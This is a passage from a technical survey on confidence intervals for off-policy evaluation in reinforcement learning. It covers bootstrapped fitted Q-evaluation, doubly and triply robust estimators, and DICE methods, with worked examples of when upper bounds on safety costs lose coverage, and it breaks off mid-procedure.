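A doubly robust bootstrap did even worse on these robots than bootstrapped importance weighting, so Kostrikov and Nachum left it out of their plots. In contrast, it was among the best methods in Hanna and colleagues' Mountain Car results. Ensembles of networks trained on the full dataset without resampling also gave poor intervals.

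The robot tests used five runs per setting, which is too few to measure coverage. A method with 80% coverage would produce intervals containing the true value in all five runs about a third of the time.

### Linear Q-functions

In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that transitions are independent and resample whole episodes. For Q-functions that are linear in features φ(s, a), they prove that FQE's error, scaled by the square root of the sample size, converges to a normal distribution. The bootstrap errors converge to the same distribution, so the interval's coverage approaches its stated level. No unbiased estimator has a lower variance than that of this limiting distribution.

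The main assumption is policy completeness. The function class must contain the cost function and, for every function in the class, that function's expected value one step later under the target policy. Suppose the class consists of linear functions of a car's speed. If the expected next speed is a linear function of the current speed, every regression target stays linear on average. If air resistance adds a term in the square of the speed, the targets are no longer all linear on average, and each backward step can introduce a new error. Adding the square of the speed as a feature may not help, because the class must then also represent the expected square of the next speed.

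Policy completeness is stronger than requiring the true Q-function to be in the class. Hao and colleagues cite a proof that the weaker condition isn't enough for efficient evaluation.

The limiting variance shows what the logs must contain:

σ² = Σ νₕᵀ M⁻¹ Ωₕₖ M⁻¹ νₖ, summed over all pairs of steps h and k.

Here νₕ is the target policy's average feature vector at step h, and M is the average of φφᵀ over the logged transitions. Ωₕₖ is the same average, but with each φφᵀ multiplied by the prediction errors of the true Q-functions for steps h and k on that transition. The variance is large when the target policy's average features point in a direction the logs rarely cover.

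The logs therefore have to cover every direction in feature space, but not every state and action. If cost is linear in speed, logs of cars at 30 and 50 km/h determine the prediction at 70. Kostrikov and Nachum's theorem requires data at 70, whereas here the assumption of linearity replaces those data.

The theorem also assumes that the target policy is fixed in advance. Nearly all results in this area do the same, according to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

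### A faster bootstrap can lose rare accidents

Running FQE hundreds of times is slow, so Hao and colleagues propose a faster method. For each replicate, they randomly choose s distinct episodes from the K logged ones and run FQE on this subset. They then draw K episodes with replacement from the subset, run FQE again, and record the difference between the two estimates. Processing only s distinct episodes saves a lot of time when s is much smaller than K. They set s = K^γ and describe γ above 0.5 as relatively safe.

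For rare costs, a value near 0.5 can remove the margin entirely. Suppose 10 of 10,000 logged episodes contain an accident that costs 1,000, and the target policy is the logging policy. The estimate is then the average logged cost, 1.0, and the ordinary bootstrap gives an upper bound of 1.5.

With γ = 0.5, each subset has 100 episodes, and about 90% of subsets contain no accident. The error in those replicates is exactly zero. The error is negative in about half of the remaining 10%, or just under 5% of all replicates, so the 5% quantile is zero and the "95%" upper bound equals the estimate. With γ = 0.7, about half of the subsets would contain an accident and the problem would largely disappear.

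### Cliff Walking, Mountain Car and sepsis

Hao and colleagues tested 90% bootstrap intervals in Cliff Walking, a noisy grid much like the one that Wang and colleagues used later. They used 100 resamples per interval and three logging policies, one of them identical to the target policy. Coverage approached 90% as the number of episodes increased. The bootstrap intervals were nearly as narrow as intervals built from the true error distribution, and much narrower than those from concentration inequalities. With 10 episodes the bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and Hao and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap with more than 50 episodes.

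That threshold is a rule of thumb for this kind of task. In the tests described earlier, whole-episode intervals came close to their stated coverage with 10 episodes in RiverSwim, but were too wide to use with 50 episodes in off-policy Cliff-walking. The number of episodes matters less than how many of them contain the events that determine the cost.

In Mountain Car, Hao and colleagues used a linear Q-function with 400 features, each a smooth bump centred on a different combination of position and speed. This class is not guaranteed to be complete, but the bootstrap intervals still contained the true value and were much narrower than intervals from a concentration inequality for the same estimator.

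The last test used a simulator of sepsis treatment in intensive care, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for reaching a life-critical state. The Q-function was a small neural network, which the linear theory doesn't cover. Hao and colleagues evaluated two policies on the same logs and drew joint confidence regions from 100, 300 and 500 episodes. They plotted the true values against these regions but reported no coverage rate.

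They also used the shared resamples to estimate the correlation between the two policies' errors, which helps in deciding whether a new policy is less costly than an old one. If each estimate has a standard error of 2, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 when the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.9 when their correlation is 0.9.

### Resampling transitions or episodes

Kostrikov and Nachum resample individual transitions. Hao and colleagues resample complete episodes and argue that resampling transitions gives the wrong error distribution, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. Su and colleagues make the same objection and add that the method requires a logging policy that doesn't change over time.

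Hao and colleagues compared bootstrap intervals with the interval from the true error distribution, which for the grid task Cliff Walking was −20.44 to −19.74. Resampling episodes gave −20.40 to −19.74, while resampling transitions gave −20.52 to −19.58, which is 34% too wide. In Taxi, another grid task, resampling transitions gave an interval that was 56% too wide.

The published variances for Cliff Walking, 0.45 for the true distribution and 0.082 for transitions, seem to contradict this, probably because the 0.45 has a misplaced decimal point. A 90% interval 0.70 wide corresponds to a variance of about 0.045 if the errors are normal.

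Hao and colleagues' variance formula suggests that transition resampling can be consistent, although they conclude that it is not. FQE's error comes from the differences between each prediction and what followed. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the function class is complete, these differences average zero whatever happened earlier in the episode. Differences from separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, so Ω contains only products of errors from the same transition, and resampling transitions can reproduce this variance. It would give the wrong variance in large samples if the recorded state left out something that affects later steps, or if the function class were incomplete, because the differences could then be correlated within an episode.

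Results from *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* support this reading. The table shows the coverage and average width of 95% intervals in Cliff-walking, using logs collected under the target policy.

| Logged episodes | Resampled episodes: coverage | Average width | Resampled transitions: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 20.1 | 100% | 117.3 |
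| 50 | 95% | 10.0 | 97% | 26.7 |
| 100 | 94% | 7.3 | 96% | 8.4 |
| 200 | 93% | 5.0 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.3 | 94% | 3.2 |

Resampling transitions and resampling whole episodes give very different results with 10 episodes and nearly the same results with 200 or more. When a different policy collected the logs, the transition intervals averaged 2,370 wide with 50 episodes, about 2.5 times the width of the whole-episode intervals, and 264 wide with 100 episodes, about 4 times the width. With 200 episodes, the widths were almost the same.

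A likely reason for the extreme widths is that resampling individual transitions can remove the way out of a state. Every complete episode in this task reaches an end, so if the target policy collected the logs, a resample of complete episodes contains a route from every visited state to an end. A resample of transitions might keep a move that bumped into a wall and lose the one that led away from it. The evaluated agent then stays in that state and keeps incurring cost.

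If that is the reason, the extra width doesn't make an upper bound on cost safer, because the very high costs of a stuck agent extend the pivot interval downwards. Resampling transitions therefore offers little benefit to an evaluator with complete episodes, but it remains an option for logs that contain only fragments of episodes.

### Neural networks

*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory from linear functions to almost any smooth function with a fixed number of parameters. It proves that FQE's error is asymptotically normal and that resampling episodes reproduces the error's distribution. The function must be three times continuously differentiable, its parameters must lie in a bounded set, and policy completeness must still hold. If completeness fails, the results describe only the statistical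 error, and the evaluator has to account for the approximation error separately.

They also prove that the evaluator can give each episode a random positive weight instead of resampling. With exponentially distributed weights, every episode stays in every replicate, so a replicate can't drop the only example of an action and switch back to a prior. This doesn't help if the logs contain no example of the action.

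The theorem doesn't directly apply to neural networks as they are used in practice. It requires a unique set of correct parameters, but swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function. It also assumes that each regression reaches an exact optimum, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. It doesn't cover activation functions with a kink, which many networks use. Zhang and colleagues write that extending the result to them is "not difficult" but don't do so. The theorem also requires regularisation to fade faster than one over the square root of the number of episodes, but Kostrikov and Nachum used a fixed weight decay and got very inaccurate intervals without it.

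Few studies have measured coverage for networks. The robot tests had five runs per setting, the sepsis test reported no coverage rate, and the 2026 studies by Wang and colleagues and Su and colleagues used only tables. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) builds intervals for continuous problems differently. It trains a generative model on part of the logs, generates synthetic episodes, and corrects the resulting estimate with reweighted real episodes. Its tests covered inventory control, robotics, a sepsis simulator and real hospital records. The paper reports that its intervals consistently contained the true value where those from earlier methods did not, although some baselines that used only real data also gave correct intervals. For a policy's average value over all starting states, the correction is a form of doubly robust estimation.

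## When can an interval around a doubly robust estimate be trusted?

A doubly robust estimate uses reweighted logged data to correct errors in the Q-function that FQE would leave in place. The correction needs a density ratio, which the evaluator usually has to learn too. Errors in the Q-function and the ratio can leave the true cost outside the interval even when the estimate is close to it.

### A prediction plus a weighted correction

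The version for long or endless tasks comes from Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*. For a discounted cost it is

Ĵ_c = mean of V̂(s₀) + 1/(1 − γ) · mean of ω̂(s, a) · [ c + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ].

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the actions the target policy might take in state s. The first mean, over starting states, is the ordinary FQE estimate. The second mean is over the n logged transitions.

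The term in square brackets is the Bellman error. Q̂(s, a) predicts the cost from this step onwards, while c + γV̂(s′) combines the cost observed at this step with a prediction for the rest. If the Q-function is right, the two agree on average.

The density ratio ω is a state-action pair's share of the target policy's discounted visits, divided by its share of the logs. Weighting by ω turns an average over the logs into an average over the target policy's discounted visits. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) converts a per-step average into a discounted total.

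Suppose every step costs 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true policy cost is 10. If Q̂ is 8 everywhere, each Bellman error is 1 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = 0.2. The true density ratios average 1 over the logs, so the correction is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 and the estimate is 8 + 2 = 10. If Q̂ is 10 everywhere, every Bellman error is zero, so the estimate is 10 even if the density ratios are wrong.

The same thing happens in general. With the true Q-function, the Bellman errors average zero at every state and action, so the weights don't matter. With the true density ratio, the correction equals the target policy's expected total of

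Σₜ γᵗ [ cₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ].

Each V̂ term cancels against the next, which leaves J_c minus the mean of V̂(s₀). The first term of the estimate adds that mean back, so the result is J_c however inaccurate Q̂ is.

### Building the normal-approximation bound

To get a 95% upper bound on cost, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Split the logged episodes at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit Q̂ and ω̂.
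3. For each transition in the second half, compute a score: the mean of V̂(s₀) plus ω̂ times the Bellman error, divided by 1 − γ.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every transition has a score. The average of all n scores is Ĵ_c.
5. Compute the standard deviation σ̂ of the scores. The standard error is σ̂/√n.
6. Set U = Ĵ_c + 1.645 σ̂/√n.

In step 3, only the product of the weight and the Bellman error is divided by 1 − γ.

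Splitting the data reveals a flexible Q-function's errors by measuring them on the half it wasn't fitted to. On the training half, a network that memorised the costs would have Bellman errors near zero, so both the correction and the standard error would almost vanish. Kallus and Uehara's proof without splitting limits how complex the fitted functions can be, but with splitting it allows almost any learning method. For a single long log, they cut the record into four blocks and score each block with functions fitted on a block that isn't next to it.

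The standard error depends heavily on the density ratios. Suppose γ is 0.95, there are 10,000 logged transitions, and the Bellman errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. If the target policy visits states and actions exactly as often as the logs do, the standard error is 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.1. If half of the target policy's visits instead fall on 1% of the logs, the density ratio there is 50, and the standard error rises to about 0.5. Bringing it back down to 0.1 would take 25 times as much data.

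Kallus and Uehara prove that, under conditions on the logs and the fitting errors, the estimate is asymptotically normal and the interval's coverage approaches its stated level. The estimate is also semiparametrically efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without further assumptions about the environment. This efficiency makes the interval narrow, which is useful only if the interval is centred near the policy's true cost.

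The conditions on the logs can be hard to meet in safety problems. When transitions come from whole trajectories, the theory assumes that the logging process has reached a steady state and that distant time steps are nearly independent. A log whose episodes end at the first accident has no such steady state. Kallus and Uehara still expect convergence as the number of episodes grows, provided the data support is good, but they say the rate is hard to characterise.

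Treating the scores as uncorrelated also relies on Q̂ converging to the true Q-function. If it converges to a different function, its Bellman errors can be correlated within an episode, for the reason given in the previous section, and the standard error σ̂/√n may be too small. It would be safer to sum the corrections within each episode and estimate the standard error from the spread between episodes.

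### The bias is a product of two errors

Since the true density ratio would make the estimate exact on average, any bias must come from the error in ω̂. For fixed fitted functions, it is

bias = 1/(1 − γ) · E_log[ (ω̂ − ω) · e ],

where e(s, a) is the expected Bellman error of Q̂. In the example where every step costs 1, suppose the fitted ratios are all 0.8 instead of 1. The bias is then 10 × (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.4, and the estimate is 9.6. The Q-function alone was too low by 2.

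By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most a constant times the product of the typical errors in ω̂ and Q̂. The standard error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so the bias becomes negligible by comparison if this product shrinks faster than that. Both errors can therefore shrink more slowly than the standard error. If they shrink at the same rate, that rate has to be faster than n^(−1/4). If one shrinks more slowly, the other can compensate by shrinking faster. For example, rates of n^(−0.4) and n^(−0.15) are enough because their product is n^(−0.55).

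The product is a worst case. The bias is largest when the two errors occur in the same states, and with safety costs they may well do so. Suppose a hazardous region makes up 1% of the logs and 10% of the target policy's discounted visits, so its true ratio is 10. With few examples there, a regularised fit might estimate the ratio as 6. The same shortage of examples might make Q̂ too low, leaving an average Bellman error of +0.5 in the region. With γ at 0.95, the bias is 20 × 0.01 × (6 − 10) × 0.5 = −0.4. The estimated cost is too low because the method underweights the transitions that would have raised it.

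### Why a consistent estimate can have an invalid interval

With n = 10,000 and every constant set to one, the standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the Q-function and the density ratio each have an error of 0.1, the bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is one standard error. When the bias makes the cost estimate too low, the 95% upper bound has 74% coverage, by the formula in the opening section.

At this sample size, a rate of n^(−1/4) gives an error of 0.1. The table compares this rate with a faster and a slower one, assuming throughout that the bias makes the estimated cost too low.

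| Each error shrinks as | Bias in standard errors, n = 10,000 | Actual coverage | Bias in standard errors, n = 1,000,000 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.2 | 92% | 0.1 | 94% |
| n^(−1/4) | 1 | 74% | 1 | 74% |
| n^(−1/6) | 4.6 | 0.1% | 10 | almost 0% |

In the last row, the estimate's bias falls from 0.046 to 0.01 as data accumulate and would reach zero with unlimited data, so the estimate is consistent. But the standard error falls faster, from 0.01 to 0.001, so the interval narrows around the estimate more quickly than the estimate approaches the true cost.

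Double robustness therefore guarantees less about the interval than about the estimate. Kallus and Uehara's proof of consistency doesn't establish how fast the estimate converges or how its error is distributed. Under the stronger assumption that one function converges to the truth as fast as n^(−1/2) while the other converges to a wrong limit, the estimate's error also shrinks as n^(−1/2). The part of this error that comes from fitting is then comparable in size to the standard error, and σ̂ may not account for it.

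Their experiment on the Taxi grid task shows the first kind of robustness. They added noise with a mean of 1 to either the Q-function or the density ratio, and repeated each test 200 times on a single trajectory of up to 400,000 steps. At the longest trajectory length, the doubly robust estimate had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. A low mean squared error doesn't establish that an interval around the estimate would contain the true value.

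Statisticians have the same problem with one-step causal estimates, such as the effect of a drug. *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (2019) warns that the usual interval can cover too rarely even in large samples, because the bias may match or exceed the standard error. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) shows that if we know only the error rates for the two functions, no estimator can be guaranteed to converge faster than the product of the errors. A valid interval from fits that converge more slowly therefore requires an extra assumption.

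One-step problems are easier when the logging policy is known, because its action probabilities give the density ratio exactly. In the five simulated environments of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), two stabilised doubly robust methods had coverage close to the stated level, even though the logging policy changed as it learned. In a sequential problem, known action probabilities don't determine how often each policy reaches each state. The evaluator must either learn the ratio of those frequencies or multiply the ratios of action probabilities over the whole episode, which produces very large weights.

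### Three states on a circle

*Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to isolate the rate condition. An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise between states A, B and C, and each move fails 10% of the time, leaving it in place. Reaching A earns a reward of 1, which could equally be a cost. The logging policy chooses directions at random. The target policy moves towards A from B or C, and in a random direction from A.

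In a problem this small, Shi and colleagues could use the true Q-function and density ratio. They added random noise to both, with a standard deviation that shrank as n^(−1/2), n^(−1/4) or n^(−1/6), and computed 90% intervals in 200 repetitions. The ordinary doubly robust interval reached 90% coverage when the noise shrank as n^(−1/2) and fell short at the two slower rates.

The noise was centred on zero, so the example doesn't show what happens when fitting errors always make a hazard's estimated cost too low. The intervals were also two-sided, so the results don't show how often an upper bound on cost would fail. But the test isolates the rate problem, since the logging policy tried every action often and nothing was misspecified.

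### Why high-dimensional states break the rate condition

Shi and colleagues argue that realistic problems will often be on the wrong side of n^(−1/4). For a Q-function with smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and a state described by d numbers, the error of a deep Q-network shrinks as

n^(−β/(2β + d)).

This is faster than n^(−1/4) only if d is less than 2β. Their diabetes simulator has a 15-dimensional state, so the Q-function would need more than seven derivatives to meet this condition. If it had two derivatives, the rate would be n^(−2/19). With constants of one, 10,000 transitions would give an error of 0.38, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take about three billion transitions. If the density ratio also had an error of 0.38, the bias would be 14 standard errors.

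These rates describe the hardest functions of a given smoothness. A Q-function that depends mainly on two or three of the 15 numbers could be much easier to learn, so the calculation gives a reason to doubt the interval but doesn't prove that it fails.

Shi and colleagues expect the density ratio to be harder to learn than the Q-function. Nobody observes a density ratio, so an evaluator can't regress on examples of it. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a newer method that fits the ratio in repeated steps, much as FQE fits a Q-function. The method needs the function class to contain the true ratio, but it doesn't need the completeness condition that FQE theory relies on.

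The new method still suffers from the curse of dimension. If the logarithm of the ratio is linear in d known features, the error shrinks as fast as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which easily meets the n^(−1/4) condition. For general smooth functions, van der Laan and Kallus give the same kind of rate as above, but only when the smoothness exceeds d/2. A valid interval in a high-dimensional problem therefore needs some structure that makes the functions easy to learn.

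### Correcting the Q-function before using it

Shi and colleagues reduce the bias by applying the doubly robust correction twice. The usual formula corrects one number, the average of V̂ over starting states. The same idea can correct Q̂ at each state and action:

Q̂₂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) + 1/(1 − γ) · mean of τ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ | s, a) · [ Bellman error of transition i ].

The new function τ is a conditional density ratio. It compares how often the target policy would visit (sᵢ, aᵢ) after starting from (s, a) with how often (sᵢ, aᵢ) appears in the logs. The average bias of Q̂₂ is of the order of the error in Q̂ times the error in τ̂. Putting Q̂₂ into the usual doubly robust formula multiplies this bias by the error in ω̂, so the final bias is a product of three errors.

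In the example with n = 10,000 and errors shrinking as n^(−1/6), each error is 0.215. A product of two gives a bias of 4.6 standard errors. A product of three gives one standard error, and coverage rises from almost nothing to 74%. Another round of debiasing adds a fourth factor and brings coverage to 92%. In general, the interval is valid if

α_Q + (m − 1)α_τ + α_ω > 1/2,

where each α is the exponent at which an error shrinks and m − 1 is the number of rounds. For any positive exponents, some number of rounds is enough. This doesn't contradict the 2024 limit on what an estimator can achieve, because the method uses a third function that the evaluator must also be able to learn.

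In the three-state example, the interval with this correction reached 90% coverage at all three noise rates. The theory for one round requires errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/6), so the interval probably succeeded at exactly that rate partly because the noise was small. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2n^(−1/6) for the Q-function and 0.04n^(−1/6) for the ratios.

Shi and colleagues call the estimate "triply robust" because it is consistent if any one of the three functions is estimated consistently. The condition on τ is not fully independent of the one on ω, because averaging τ over the target policy's starting states and actions gives ω. An evaluator who had learned τ well could therefore already compute a good density ratio for the ordinary doubly robust estimate. The main benefit of the triply robust estimate is its smaller bias when all three fits are mediocre.

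The conditional ratio is also the hardest function to learn. It takes two states as input, which doubles the dimension to 30 in the diabetes problem. If the function has two derivatives, α_τ would be 2/34, and the condition would require m = 6. Computation grows exponentially in m, and Shi and colleagues used m = 2 and m = 3. In their larger experiments, they didn't check how well τ̂ fitted because the true function was too difficult to obtain. If τ̂ is inaccurate enough, a round of debiasing can increase the bias.

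### CartPole and diabetes

The larger experiments used two simulators. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and Shi and colleagues added a little noise to its motion. In the diabetes simulator, which they calibrated to patient data, the policy chooses one of five insulin doses each hour. The target policies were close to optimal. The logging policies chose actions more randomly, and the researchers varied how random they were.

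The basic setting had 20 episodes. Each episode had 300 steps in CartPole and 200 in diabetes, for totals of 6,000 and 4,000 transitions. The discount factor was 0.98 for CartPole and 0.95 for diabetes. Random forests estimated the Q-functions, and neural networks estimated the ratios. The researchers built 90% and 95% intervals in 200 repetitions of each setting.

Shi and colleagues report that their intervals reached the stated coverage in every setting, while the ordinary doubly robust intervals did not. Their intervals were slightly wider than the ordinary ones, and m = 2 and m = 3 gave nearly the same results. Intervals from stepwise importance weighting were much wider than both. With 200 repetitions, an observed coverage rate near 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so small shortfalls would be hard to detect.

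The two methods had similar root mean squared errors, but only the debiased method had valid intervals. An evaluator who compared only their accuracy would have had no reason to prefer it. The debiased method had less bias but more variance, which left its total error about the same. Reducing bias still matters a great deal for coverage, because the standard error measures only variance.

The intervals work better in the diabetes simulation than the worst-case rates suggest. Assuming two derivatives and constants of one, those rates imply a bias of several standard errors at this sample size, even with m = 3. The simulated glucose level follows a linear equation plus noise, so the Q-function may be much easier to learn than a typical function of 15 variables. It could be harder to learn in a problem with sudden hazards, where the expected cost jumps at a boundary.

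### Testing for a bias that is too large

An evaluator can sometimes detect that an interval is invalid. The tests in the 2019 paper on one-step causal estimates measure part of the bias and compare it with the standard error, without assuming anything about how smooth the fitted functions are. They can give an upper confidence bound on the interval's actual coverage, for example evidence that a "95%" interval covers the truth at most 60% of the time.

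A passed test is weaker evidence, because the unmeasured part of the bias may still be large. For example, in one simulation in *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (2023), the ordinary interval had 0% coverage. Correcting the part of the bias that 256 basis functions could capture raised coverage to 33%, and using 1,024 functions raised it to 82%. Both corrections were idealised, because they used the true covariances of the basis functions. An equivalent test for sequential problems would also have to deal with learned visit frequencies.

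### When density ratios are large or undefined

Double robustness gives no protection for actions that the logging policy never takes. For such an action the density ratio is undefined, Q̂ is a guess, and the logs contain no Bellman errors that could correct it. A randomised experiment doesn't guarantee enough coverage either. In *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) point out that random assignment ensures that both treatments appear in the data, but doesn't ensure that the data include the states that months of continued treatment would lead to.

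They restrict the shape of the Q-function so that the estimate depends less on extreme ratios. If the restriction is wrong, the interval covers the value implied by the best restricted approximation, which may differ from the true cost.

Another remedy is to cap the ratios. Standard theory assumes that the ratios have an upper limit, but *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) shows that a suitably truncated estimate keeps the usual large-sample behaviour as long as the squared ratio has a finite average. In a finite dataset, however, capping a ratio has the same effect as estimating it too low. Capping the hazardous region's ratio at 6 in the earlier example would produce the same underestimate of 0.4.

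van der Laan and Kallus offer a version of their method that stops counting at the first state and action outside the logs' support. For non-negative rewards, this gives a value that is too low, which is the cautious direction. Applied directly to costs, it would count everything after that point as free, so the evaluator should first convert each step's cost into a non-negative reward, as in the opening section.

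### How the weighted doubly robust bootstrap works

Hanna and colleagues avoid learning a density ratio by using the product of action-probability ratios along each episode. Let ρₜ be this product up to step t. Dividing by its sum over all the logged episodes gives normalised weights wₜ that add up to 1 at each step. The estimate is

Ĵ_c = mean of V̂(s₀) + Σ over episodes and steps of γᵗ wₜ [ cₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

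Like Kallus and Uehara's formula, this estimate combines a prediction with a weighted sum of Bellman errors. The Q-function comes from a learned model of the environment. The evaluator resamples whole episodes, recomputes the weights and the estimate for each resample, and takes the percentile bound as before.

Hanna and colleagues fit the model once, on all the data, and reuse it in every resample. Refitting would take a lot of computation, and in large samples it isn't needed for consistency, because the weighted errors correct a wrong model. But the spread of the estimates then leaves out the uncertainty in the model. Suppose a dangerous action appears once in the logs, and a tabular model reproduces its outcome. The Bellman error for that transition is then zero, and every resample keeps the same prediction for the action. The bootstrap interval therefore includes no uncertainty about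 the action's outcome, even though it was observed only once. Fitting the model on separate episodes would expose some of this error.

Normalised weights also bias small-sample estimates towards the logging policy's cost. If there is only one logged episode, its weight is 1 whatever actions it contains. Suppose a one-step task has a cautious action that costs 0 and a risky action that costs 40. The logging policy takes the risky action one time in eight, so its policy cost is 5. The target policy takes it half the time, so its policy cost is 20. A rough simulator predicts that the risky action costs 20.

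The simulator alone puts the target policy's cost at 10. With plenty of data, the correction adds half of the missing 20, which brings the estimate to 20. With one episode, it adds an eighth on average, so the expected estimate is 12.5. Without any simulator, the expected estimate would be 5, the logging policy's cost. A better model therefore weakens the pull towards the logging policy, and a perfect model removes it.

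This pull makes the bound on cost too low when the logging policy was the safer one. That is common because people tend to collect data with cautious policies. Resampling doesn't reveal the error. With eight logged episodes, there is a 34% chance that none contains the risky action. If none does, every resample gives an estimate of 10, so the upper bound is also 10, half the true cost.

Hanna and colleagues note that the pull towards the logging policy's cost is harmless if the only question is whether the target policy improves on the logging policy. If the logging policy has a cost of 5 and the target policy has a cost of 20, an estimate pulled from 20 towards 5 still tends to stay above 5, so the target policy still looks worse. The pull can cause an error when the target policy must meet a fixed cost budget. With a budget of 15, an estimate of 12.5 would wrongly put the target policy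 within the budget.

### Choosing between the two intervals

The weighted bootstrap suits short episodes with recorded action probabilities. It doesn't use a learned density ratio, so it avoids the product bias, and its small-sample bias shrinks as data accumulate. It can also reflect a skewed distribution of costs, unlike the normal interval, which extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. In Hanna and colleagues' two tasks, described earlier, its error rates were mostly near or below the permitted 5%.

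Over long episodes, the products of ratios become so uneven that a few episodes carry nearly all the weight. A log of several hundred episodes can then behave like a log of only a few, with the same pull towards the logging policy. This may partly explain why a doubly robust bootstrap did so badly on Kostrikov and Nachum's simulated robots.

The normal interval with a learned density ratio works better for long episodes and doesn't require the logging policy's action probabilities. It also treats every transition as a data point, so its standard error can be small even with 20 episodes. But the smaller the standard error, the more a given bias reduces the interval's coverage. With 6,000 transitions, a bias of 2% of the scores' standard deviation is about one and a half standard errors.

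## How do distribution-correction methods give likelihood-based and Bayesian intervals?

The density ratio that corrects a doubly robust estimate can also be used alone to estimate cost. Methods that learn this ratio from the logs are called distribution correction estimation, or DICE. Two of them also give intervals. CoinDICE computes the range of costs obtained by slightly reweighting the logs. BayesDICE treats the ratio as uncertain and computes a probability distribution for it.

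### One ratio for each state and action

As before, ω(s, a) is the target policy's discounted share of visits to a state and action, divided by their share of the logs. The policy cost is then

J_c = 1/(1 − γ) · E_log[ ω(s, a) · c(s, a) ].

Each transition has a single weight, however long the episode, so the weights don't multiply over time as they do in importance weighting.

The evaluator can learn ω from a balance condition that it has to satisfy, called the flow identity. The target policy's visits to a state and action come either from episodes that start there or from the step before. For any function f, this means that

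E_log[ ω(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′) ) ] = (1 − γ) · E[ f(s₀, a₀) ],

where the target policy chooses a₀ and a′. The logs and the starting states supply everything in this equation except ω. The logging policy's action probabilities don't appear, so the logs can come from several unknown policies.

Suppose a robot starts outside a hazardous zone and, under the target policy, has a 10% chance of being in the zone at each later step. Each step in the zone costs 1, γ is 0.9, and 3% of the logged steps are in the zone. Let f be 1 inside the zone and 0 elsewhere. Since ω averages 1 over the logs, the identity becomes 0.03ω − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so the ratio in the zone is 3. The policy cost is 10 × 0.03 × 3 = 0.9.

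### The linear program and its Lagrangian

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, start from a linear program, which means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For costs, the program is to minimise

(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s₀, a₀) ]

over all functions Q that satisfy, at every state and action,

Q(s, a) ≥ c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Repeatedly substituting this constraint into itself shows that any allowed Q is at least the total discounted cost from (s, a) onwards. The true Q-function meets the constraint with equality, so it is the smallest allowed Q.

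Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual maximises the average cost over all distributions of visits that satisfy the flow identity. Only the target policy's own distribution satisfies it, so the maximum is the average cost under that distribution.

A Lagrangian combines the two programs by attaching a price to each constraint:

L(Q, ω) = (1 − γ) · mean of Q(s₀, a₀) + mean over the logs of ω(s, a) · [ c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

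The solution minimises L over Q and maximises it over ω ≥ 0. If Q violates the constraint somewhere, the bracketed term there is positive, and increasing ω there makes L arbitrarily large. The minimising Q must therefore satisfy the constraint everywhere. The optimal values of ω are the density ratios.

L is the doubly robust formula from the previous section, multiplied by 1 − γ to give an average cost per step. Here a single optimisation fits both Q and ω, whereas Kallus and Uehara fit them separately and then combine them. For fixed-length episodes without discounting, Dai and colleagues use a separate ratio for each time step.

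### Reweighting the logs

CoinDICE gets its interval from empirical likelihood, which measures uncertainty by reweighting the observed data. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* lists empirical likelihood as one of four ways to build off-policy intervals, along with concentration inequalities, normal approximations and the bootstrap.

The estimate normally gives each of the n logged transitions a weight of 1/n. CoinDICE considers every set of weights wᵢ that is close enough to equal. If the chi-square divergence measures closeness, the condition is

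Σᵢ (n wᵢ − 1)² ≤ ξ.

The sets of weights that satisfy this constraint form a ball of radius ξ. Each set implies slightly different transition probabilities and therefore different density ratios, so the flow identity must hold under each set. The lowest and highest policy costs over the ball are the interval's endpoints.

In the earlier braking example, 10 of 100 logged episodes contained a skid that cost 50, and the estimated cost was 5. The problem has one step and the target and logging policies are the same, so only the weights matter. With ξ = 2.71, the weighting in the ball that maximizes the estimated cost increases each skid's weight by 49% and reduces every other episode's by 5.5%. The resulting upper bound is 7.5, the same as the bootstrap's. In a sample this small, other divergences give slightly different bounds: 7.6 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 7.8 for the original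 form of empirical likelihood.

CoinDICE solves one optimisation problem for each end of the interval, whereas a bootstrap would repeat the whole fit hundreds of times. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it computes the upper bound on cost as follows.

1. Start with equal weights and any Q and ω.
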